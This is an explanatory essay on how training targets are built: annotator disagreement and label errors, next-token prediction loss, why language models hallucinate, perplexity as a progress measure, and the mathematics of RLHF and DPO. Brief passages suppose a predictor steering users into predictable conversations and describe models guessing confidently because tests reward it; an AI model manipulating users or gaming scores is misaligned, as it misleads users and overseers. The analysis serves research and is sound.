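A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) lists some low values from medicine: 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer, 0.29 for finding signs of reduced blood flow in recordings of brain activity, and 0.23 for one task in reading heart traces. If two doctors each answer "yes" to half of all cases, they would agree on 50% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 means that they agree on 62.5%. A hospital that trained a model on one doctor's answers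 instead of the other's would then change more than a third of the labels.

Expertise still helps when there is a right answer. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers commonly use for testing. One image was labelled "Saharan horned viper" but showed a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to anyone but a specialist. They confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They also cite earlier work in which one expert's label was more accurate than the average of ten crowd labels on such fine distinctions.

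AI models now label data too. In one set of difficult images where GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, disagreed with trained human annotators, the humans accepted its label or added it to their own about half the time, and were right the rest of the time. Volkov and colleagues concluded that people and models together produced better labels than either did alone.

Where the question is what people prefer, expertise doesn't settle whom to ask. Högberg and colleagues point to a language model that OpenAI trained with feedback from 40 contractors, whom its developers described as unrepresentative of the people who would use it. ("Comparisons as the target" explains this kind of training.)

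### Merging the answers

Most datasets have room for one label per example, so developers have to combine the annotators' answers, usually by majority vote. Voting works well against independent mistakes. If three annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

But if each annotator is right only 40% of the time, which could easily happen with two lookalike snakes, the same formula gives 0.352. The voted label is then less likely to be right than a single annotator's answer, and adding more annotators who confuse the snakes just as often would make it less likely still.

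Some evidence suggests that merging several people's labels finds a common signal. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models generally agreed more closely with the majority label of three human coders than with the coders individually. This could happen because voting removes personal quirks, but it could also happen if the models and most of the coders shared a mistake.

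Some of the best-known datasets still contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then showed each flagged example to five online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and in ImageNet about 6% were. The newer review by Volkov and colleagues puts ImageNet's figure at about 12%. A third of ImageNet's images have more than one valid label, and 3.8% show nothing from any of its thousand classes.

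The way ImageNet's makers used votes explains some of this. They searched the web for a term such as "computer mouse" and asked workers whether each result showed one. A vote could confirm that a photograph of a desk contained a mouse, but it couldn't show that "keyboard", "phone" or "desk" were equally good labels, because nobody had asked about them.

Harder test sets can have more label errors, because many of the examples that models get wrong are mislabeled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard are wrong, although part of that estimate depends on a single annotator.

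A powerful network can learn the errors in its labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that on mislabelled test images, larger networks were better than smaller ones at matching the original labels but worse at matching the corrected labels, which represent the answers people wanted. Correcting the existing errors didn't change how the models ranked overall. But if mislabelled images became 6% more prevalent in ImageNet, the small network ResNet-18 would match the corrected labels better than the larger ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50 would still match the original labels better.

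With emotions, it isn't even clear what counts as an error. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski discusses GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that annotators tagged with emotions. One comment reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Its five annotators chose excitement and joy; approval and relief; admiration; gratitude; and approval and desire. The dataset kept any emotion that at least two people had chosen, so the final label is "approval", which three of the five didn't choose. A model trained on these labels matched them better than 87% of the annotators did. Kucharski argues that the model had at best learned the rule for combining answers rather than how to understand emotions.

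The alternative to merging annotators' answers is to keep all the answers. In the earlier example, seven of ten annotators called a comment abusive, and log loss over their answers is lowest when the model predicts a probability of 0.7. If a majority vote first reduces the ten answers to a single "yes", the loss is lowest at a probability of 1. Merging the answers therefore changes what the model is trained to predict, even though the loss function is the same.

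Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared training on majority labels with training on the full distribution of annotators' labels, using three datasets with a lot of disagreement. In both cases, they trained a small network on top of a fixed pretrained model. The table gives averages over ten runs, with divergence measured from the annotators' actual label distribution.

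| Task | Annotators per example | Accuracy: majority label | Accuracy: full spread | Divergence: majority label | Divergence: full spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Ambiguous photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Singh and colleagues report an average fall in divergence of 32%, but the averages in the table give falls of 13%, 16% and 32%. Some fall was predictable, because one network trained on the same split that the measure uses. The accuracy results are more interesting, because keeping the disagreement improved accuracy on one task and made no significant difference on the others.

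Singh and colleagues go further and argue that, where annotators legitimately disagree, the spread of their answers is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of one. But the spread also includes answers from people who misread the question or clicked too quickly, and with few annotators it is only a rough estimate of how all potential annotators would answer. If 70% of all potential annotators would call a comment polite, the share in a sample of seven has a standard error of about 17 percentage points.

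The choice also matters for chatbots. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people to train language models, and keeping the raters' disagreement reduced toxic output 53% more than majority voting did. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats merging annotators' answers as a problem in social choice, the theory of how groups should combine votes. On that view, annotators do more than measure a fact with some error, and a rule for combining their answers can be unfair as well as inaccurate.

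### Is every ground truth constructed?

Högberg and colleagues conclude from choices like these that people construct every ground truth and could have constructed others for the same task. They propose the term "situated reliability" for the idea that a dataset is reliable only in a particular context, and they want researchers to build several ground truths for a task and compare the results.

The clearest example from Högberg and colleagues is a model that classifies the surface of Mars to help choose a rover's landing site. It was 74% accurate with 14 types of terrain. A new model, trained on the same pixels grouped into 5 broader classes, reached 92%. They argue that neither version is right until someone says what the map is for.

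Some of that improvement comes from the scoring. If the broader scheme puts two types of terrain into one class, confusing them no longer counts as a mistake. A mission planner who needs to tell those two types apart would be better off with the model that scored 74%. The example therefore supports the position well, because accuracy alone can't determine which set of classes to use.

Högberg and colleagues also answer several objections. They argue that different choices would have produced a different record, so a dataset is not simply the best available record of natural facts. Medical experts disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers, so they shouldn't be treated as oracles or neutral sensors. More data, or more kinds of data, might help a model work in more places, but someone would still have to choose it. Documenting all these choices takes effort, but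 Högberg and colleagues consider it necessary to know where a model can be used.

Some labels are less arbitrary than others. People choose the question a label answers, but the answer sometimes depends on facts they don't control. For example, planners can decide whether loose sand should be a class on the map, but a rover can get stuck in loose sand whether or not the map includes that class.

Some labels are much more reliable than others. Northcutt and colleagues examined ten test sets and found label error rates from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% for QuickDraw (sketches). They found fewer errors where the labels were simple or people had checked them carefully. Basile and colleagues describe a spectrum from subjective to objective labels, with no real label at either extreme. They suggest using a label's place on the spectrum to decide whether to merge annotators' answers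 or keep them separate.

Agreement among annotators is only part of what makes labels well anchored, since they could all make the same mistake. A check that doesn't rely on the annotators is a better sign. Kucharski gives the example of a livestock competition that Francis Galton wrote about in 1907, where hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, but the scale could have shown that they were all wrong. The sidewinder's photographer and the blood tests in the health-care study provided similar checks. The GoEmotions labels have no such check, because nobody asked the Reddit users what they had felt.

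Högberg and colleagues could accept all this, since people also build scales and choose to use them. But how developers should handle a doubtful label depends on whether a reliable check exists. If one does, they can use it to find and correct mistakes. Otherwise, relabelling the data may only replace one group's opinion with another's.

### Labels for moral questions

Moral labels are the hardest to check independently. *AI for identifying social norm violation* tested its models on Moral Stories, a dataset of short stories written by crowd workers. Each story has a norm, an action that follows it and an action that breaks it. In one, the norm is that you should not help companies generate pollution. Sally, a biologist who wants a prestigious job, joins either a company working on sustainable agriculture or a maker of chemical fertilisers. The label correctly marks the fertiliser job as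 breaking the norm, but it doesn't settle whether Sally would be wrong to take it, and someone who thinks that fertiliser feeds people might reject the norm.

Philosophers disagree about whether any fact beyond people's opinions can make a moral label correct. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. They often point out that slavery was wrong even in societies where most people accepted it. If so, a majority can be mistaken about morality. Disagreement alone doesn't refute this view, since doctors can disagree about whether a slide shows cancer even though the patient either has it or doesn't. For a realist, moral labels are fallible evidence about moral facts, so developers have a reason to look for better-informed annotators and give them time to think.

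Anti-realists reply that the comparison with medicine fails. When two doctors disagree about a slide, further tests or the course of the disease may show who was right. Moral disputes have no comparable test that both sides accept, and many anti-realists think this is because the disputes come from differing values and not from a mistake about some hidden fact. Anti-realists can still condemn slavery, but by their own standards. Realists answer that the lack of an agreed test might only show how hard moral knowledge is to get.

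Machine learning researchers have started to move away from using a single answer without settling this dispute. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) belongs to a line of work called pluralistic alignment, which holds that a language model should account for differences in people's values. The paper trains a model to reproduce the range of answers people give to questions about values. An anti-realist might see that range as all there is to record. A realist who isn't sure which answers are correct could also want to keep the range, to avoid training the majority's mistakes into the model.

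Neither view gives developers a label they can copy. Suppose 70% of people think it would be wrong for a chatbot to help with some request. Even if that figure is accurate, the chatbot still has to help or refuse, and following the majority is itself a moral choice. Courts face a similar difficulty when the facts are open to dispute, and Balagopalan and colleagues note that legal systems resolve it with procedures, such as requiring a unanimous jury. Developers could likewise decide in advance who judges a case and how many of them have to agree. People who disagree with the verdict could then at least challenge the procedure.

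## Text as the target: predicting and imitating what people wrote

Pretraining a language model mostly avoids the problem of merging annotators' votes, because developers can use any text as training data without labeling it. The model is trained to predict what comes next in the text, and the target is whatever the person wrote.

### How a text supplies its own labels

Developers first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token, the sentence contains three training examples. The probabilities in this example are invented.

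| Input | Target | Probability the model gave the target | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the log loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In the last row, the loss would be the same whether the model put the other 98% on "music" or on an insult.

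The model gave the rest of the sentence after "I" a probability of 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.02. The three losses add up to 7.82, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. Lowering the sum therefore makes the whole text more probable under the model.

Researchers usually report the average loss per token, or a related number called perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) · [ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ]

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

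Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th target token. In the example, the log-perplexity is 2.61 and the perplexity is 13.6. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 13.6 tokens, if that were possible, would have the same perplexity.

### Matching what people wrote

In a large collection of text (a corpus), the same words can have different continuations. Suppose "The capital of Australia is" appears 100 times, followed by "Canberra" 90 times, "Sydney" 7 times and "not" 3 times. The table compares three models on those 100 passages.

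| Model | Canberra | Sydney | not | Average log loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the corpus | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.386 | 1.47 |
| More truthful | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.464 | 1.59 |
| Less certain | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.756 | 2.13 |

Because log loss is a proper loss, no model can have a lower average loss than one whose probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. The more truthful model has a higher loss because it gives "Sydney" a lower probability than the frequency with which people write it. If it gave "Sydney" a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite.

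More generally, the loss is lowest when the model matches the conditional distribution of the corpus, which is the probability of each next token given all the text before it. Longer passages contain more clues about who is writing. An encyclopedia should name Sydney as Australia's capital less often than a careless forum post does, and a good model will learn the difference. Facts about the world also help with prediction, since most people who name Australia's capital get it right.

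After a page of insults, the most likely next line may well be another insult, and a model trained to predict text learns to predict it. The corpus also contains apologies, corrections and arguments against cruelty, so the model can learn a great deal about what people consider true or kind. But the loss has no term for truth, kindness or what a future user will want. It also weights every token equally, so mispredicting a comma in a medical leaflet can increase the loss as much as mispredicting the dose.

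### New documents, same loss

A base model may respond to "How do I get red wine out of a shirt?" with another question about laundry, because questions on web pages often come in lists. To get answers instead, developers can fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with replies that people have written or approved. The model still predicts one token at a time, and the loss is still log loss, though developers often count it only over the reply:

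loss = −[ln p(first reply token | prompt) + ln p(second reply token | prompt, first reply token) + …]

The loss is now minimised by matching the distribution of replies that the demonstrators would write. If they answer politely, admit doubt or refuse certain requests, training pushes the model to do the same. The choice of documents specifies this behaviour, so the formula doesn't need a separate term for politeness. Developers also shape the objective through their choice of documents in pretraining, when they filter out spam or decide how much computer code to include.

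A model trained to imitate demonstrators also learns to reproduce their disagreements. If seven in ten demonstrators help with a request and the other three refuse, the loss is lowest when the model refuses 30% of the time, although none of them may have wanted a chatbot that decides at random. Demonstrations also give no information about how bad the alternatives are. Developers can get that information by collecting comparisons between replies, as discussed in "Comparisons as the target".

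### Which text is the model supposed to predict?

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned by next-token prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, asked what exactly its "base objective" was. Alignment researchers use this term for the objective that training optimises, as distinct from any goal the trained model ends up with. "Predict the next token" leaves open which text the tokens come from:

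- **This text:** the documents that OpenAI used for training.
- **This distribution:** any text from the same sources, collected in the same way.
- **All future text:** whatever text the model encounters from then on.

At the start of training, every training document belongs to all three sets. Predicting one of them well lowers the loss under every interpretation, and the gradients are the same under each.

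The interpretations imply different best outputs for new inputs. Suppose a user enters the opening of a news article dated 2035. If the objective covers only the training text, any continuation is as good as any other, because the article wasn't in that text. If it covers the distribution, the best continuation is probably science fiction, since most text with such a date in 2020 was science fiction. If it covers all future text, the best continuation is a forecast of the real news.

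Future text could also include conversations that the model has influenced. A system trying to predict all future text could then do well by steering users into repetitive conversations that are easy to predict. In ordinary pretraining, the documents are fixed beforehand, so this strategy cannot lower the loss.

A model that had only memorised its training documents would predict new ones badly, so a low loss on held-out documents is evidence that it has learned more than "this text" requires. But developers normally take held-out documents from the same collection as the training documents, so a low loss on them can't distinguish "this distribution" from "all future text".

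Another response is that Kokotajlo's question has no answer, because the loss is a calculation that changes the weights during training and does not determine what would count as success afterwards. "Whether the trained system pursues its loss or reward" discusses this view.

### Why fitting text produces false statements

A language model trained only on true statements can still make false ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

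Log loss rewards guessing. Suppose a document states a birthday that the model cannot predict. Spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of ln 365, or 5.9. Putting 99% on "I don't know" and spreading the rest over the dates gives a loss of 10.5, because the document states a date. The even spread accurately represents the uncertainty, but a system that generates text by sampling from it will state a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

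Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing writing with judging. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are true and E are false. Build a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the corpus and half are false ones picked at random. Then use the language model as a judge, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The result is:

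share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (share of the test misjudged) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as true and the total probability those statements have in the corpus.

The 2 comes from two kinds of mistake:

1. **Judging a false statement true.** Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If the model judges it true, the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice as much.
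2. **Judging a true statement false.** Suppose such statements make up a share m of the corpus, and therefore m/2 of the test. A calibrated model also gives a total probability of m to everything it judges false. True statements can take up at most V/E of that, because each has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest goes to false statements.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the statements above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would lower the log loss. δ is the size of the loss's slope under this scaling, so gradient descent tends to reduce it.

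The result gives a rough prediction for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen exactly once. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a version of the result without prompts or "I don't know" answers.

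The newer theorem's bound is weaker for smaller datasets because it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate in the birthday case is about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million.

Some false statements have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Models receive the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues class V3's error as a failure of the model rather than a lack of information.

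### How far the argument goes

The theorem is compatible with an ideal target that contains no false statements. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that exactly matched an error-free corpus would never make a false statement, but it would need an impossible amount of data. In the birthday case, the model makes errors because the training sample differs from the target distribution. With a real corpus, the target also contains errors, which add to the model's own.

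The theorem also does not prove that every AI system must make things up. A program could answer some questions using a database and a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would model ordinary text badly because it would not be calibrated in the sense the theorem requires. A developer could also keep the base model and add a rule that withholds answers when the model's probabilities are spread thinly. This system could fall outside the theorem, which covers statements drawn directly from the model's distribution.

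Chatbots still guess after further training, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on. Most of these tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined were graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

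"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, giving 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points for answering and 0 for saying "I don't know".

This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. It shows that guessing raises scores on these tests, but not how much of chatbots' guessing results from developers pursuing those scores. Developers can train on other rewards, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback reduces some false statements.

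Demonstrations may also contribute to false statements. In research by Gekhman and colleagues, which the paper cites, fine-tuning on new information first reduced false statements and later increased them. One possible reason is that a model imitating an expert's confident answers learns the confidence without all the knowledge behind it, a problem that changing the tests would not fix.

### Does a lower loss mean a better model?

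In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should use perplexity as a common measure of progress. Pachocki considers prediction the source of most of modern AI's intelligence. Prediction is equivalent to compression because a token with probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions produce shorter files. Pachocki also proposed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

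OpenAI's measurements support a link between loss and ability. In *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news reports that log-perplexity on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Raschka finds it striking how well next-token prediction still tracks performance on real tasks.

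Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that the loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

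| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores below o1 and o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

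Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, scores on the public version of the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. Ivanov warns that the estimate may not apply to closed models, but it suggests that both sides of the disagreement are partly right, since pretraining loss accounts for a large part of recent progress and leaves another large part unexplained.

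Comparing models by their loss per token can also mislead, because models split text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If a passage has a total loss of 60, the average is 1.2 when the passage is split into 50 tokens and 0.8 when it is split into 75. Ivanov corrected for this difference, but a comparison of published per-token figures would not.

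The lowest possible log loss on a text is the text's entropy, which nobody knows. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that this is one of four weaknesses Pachocki names. If the entropy of OpenAI's test code is 0.6, reducing the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 closed 59% of the gap to a perfect model. If it is 0.3, the same reduction closed only 33%.

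A model with a high loss can still be capable, because developers could raise the loss on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could be as capable as any other model.

Loss is an even poorer measure of usefulness. A base model with excellent perplexity may respond to the question about wine stains with more questions, and fine-tuning it to give answers can make it worse at predicting web pages. A model can even lower its loss by repeating more of the mistakes in its corpus. In the example about Australia, the model that matches the corpus has a lower loss than the more truthful model (0.386 versus 0.464), but is seven times as likely to name Sydney as the capital.

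## Comparisons as the target: how preference data become a reward

Besides demonstrations, developers collect people's judgements about which outputs are better. Choosing between two replies is often easier than writing a good one, and each choice also marks a reply to avoid.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train on these choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

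1. **Demonstrations.** Forty contractors wrote example replies, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. The result served as the reference model, the starting point for later training.
2. **Comparisons.** The contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which output they would prefer.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model's scores served as the reward.

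The contractors' choices are the target for the reward model, whose scores are then used to train the chatbot. Contractors preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The chatbot still learns the preferences of this unrepresentative group, and Ouyang and colleagues distinguish these preferences from human values in general.

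### From choices to a reward

The reward model gives each reply a number, r. To connect these numbers to people's choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

probability of choosing X over Y = e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the choice the person made:

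Bradley-Terry loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))]

If r(X) is 1 higher than r(Y) and the person chooses X, the loss is 0.31. If the person chooses Y, the loss is 1.31, and gradient descent raises r(Y) and lowers r(X). This loss is the log loss for a question with two possible answers, so if 75% of people choose X, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts 75%. That requires r(X) to be ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than r(Y).

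The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't change the loss. A high score therefore shows only that people would choose a reply over the alternatives, not that the reply is good.

The difference in fitted reward between two replies reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. If 99% of people choose a reply because it is slightly clearer, its fitted reward is 4.6 higher. If 60% choose a reply because it would save them from a serious mistake, and the other 40% mildly prefer the alternative, its fitted reward is only 0.4 higher.

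### Raising the reward while staying near the reference

In the reinforcement learning step, the chatbot's objective has a reward term and a penalty:

objective = average reward − β · KL(chatbot ‖ reference)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the same divergence that log loss contains. Here it is the average of ln(chatbot's probability / reference probability) over the chatbot's own replies. The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

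The objective has an exact optimum:

best probability of a reply = reference probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible replies, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives reply X a probability of 0.9 and reply Y 0.1, and the rewards are 0 for X and 2 for Y. With β = 1, the numerators are 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 for X and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 for Y. The best probability for Y is therefore 0.74/1.64, or about 0.45.

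Always answering Y would earn the full reward of 2, but the penalty would be ln(1/0.1) = 2.3, for a total of −0.3. Staying at the reference would score 0.2, and the optimum scores 0.49. Other values of β give very different results from the same reward:

| β | Best probability of Y |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | more than 0.9999 |

The comparisons alone therefore don't determine the target. In "Text as the target", 70% of demonstrators helped with a request and the rest refused. Suppose instead that 70% of annotators prefer the helpful reply to the refusal, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. With β = 1, the best chatbot helps 70% of the time, just as one trained on the demonstrations would. With β = 0.1, it helps more than 99.9% of the time.

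Rafailov and colleagues also solved the formula for the reward:

reward = β · ln(best probability / reference probability) + β · ln Z

Z is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two replies' rewards. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the chatbot's probabilities, which developers can minimise directly on the comparisons. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In theory it has the same optimum as the method that uses them, so any faults in the reward that the comparisons imply affect DPO too.

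### What the reward means when people disagree

The Bradley-Terry model treats all choices as coming from one set of rewards, with some noise. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer the row's reply to the column's.

| | over A | over B | over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
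| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | **0.7** |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | **0.2** |

Most people put A first, but B has the highest average win rate. If annotators see each pair equally often, fitting the Bradley-Terry loss gives rewards of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Training the chatbot hard on this reward makes it answer B. Without C in the comparisons, A's reward would have been 0.4 higher than B's.

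Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators see all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank the replies by average win rate. This ranking is the same as that of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

The reason is visible in the slopes of the loss. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the slopes are all zero when, for every reply:

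observed average win rate = predicted average win rate + λ · reward

Here λ is the strength of a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a minimum exists. Both terms on the right increase with a reply's reward, so a reply with a higher observed win rate must also have a higher reward.

B is a reasonable winner in some ways, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. But few developers who fit a reward model mean to choose a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that the loss function imposes one even when designers want to stay neutral.

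Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If just over a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop below 0.6 and A would win. To do this, an annotator would need to know roughly how others were voting, but an organised group could manage it.

Comparisons also fail to record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose mentioning the grant inconveniences 80% of users by 1 point each and benefits the other 20% by 20 points each. Mentioning it would give an average net benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points per user, but it loses the comparison by 80 to 20.

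Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always rank replies correctly by average benefit when something that affects people's choices is missing from the data. The learned ranking is correct if the missing factors add the same kind of random variation to every reply. They also warn that a system that gave full weight to intense preferences could end up serving whoever felt most strongly.

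### Duplicates and worst cases

The winner can depend on how many similar replies the dataset contains. If four nearly identical versions of A replace it in the three-way example, and people split evenly between any two versions, each version has an average win rate of 0.54 and B's falls to 0.52. A wins again, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

Procaccia and colleagues produced the same effect with text. They asked GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave romance the highest average reward. After they added near-copies of some descriptions, art received the highest average reward instead.

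Their fix weights each reply by how much of the space of possible replies lies closer to it than to any other reply in the dataset, so near-copies split the weight between them. The weighted fit is provably stable when someone adds a near-copy, and it kept the average rewards for the Paris topics roughly constant. But developers would have to decide how to measure similarity and what counts as a possible reply, and Procaccia and colleagues don't know how often near-copies cause trouble in real datasets. The weights also wouldn't stop C from determining whether A or B ranks higher, because C isn't a copy of either.

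Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit the standard method can lose. They define distortion as the highest average utility any permitted chatbot could give its users, divided by the average utility the trained one gives them, in the worst case. Each user values every reply between 0 and 1 and chooses between two replies with a Bradley-Terry probability:

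probability that a user chooses X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^−s(u(X) − u(Y)))

The number s sets how reliably people choose. At s = 5, a user picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

D = (s/2) · (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

At s = 5, D is 2.5, so some populations will get only about 40% of the benefit they could have had. This loss is unavoidable because the probability of choosing a reply levels off as the user's preference for it gets stronger. Many people who slightly prefer the other replies can therefore cancel out a few who strongly prefer one, so that each reply in every pair is chosen 50% of the time. The data then don't show which reply has the highest average utility.

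With no limit on how far the chatbot moves from the reference model, RLHF's distortion can exceed D but not D², which is 6.4 at s = 5. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with s.

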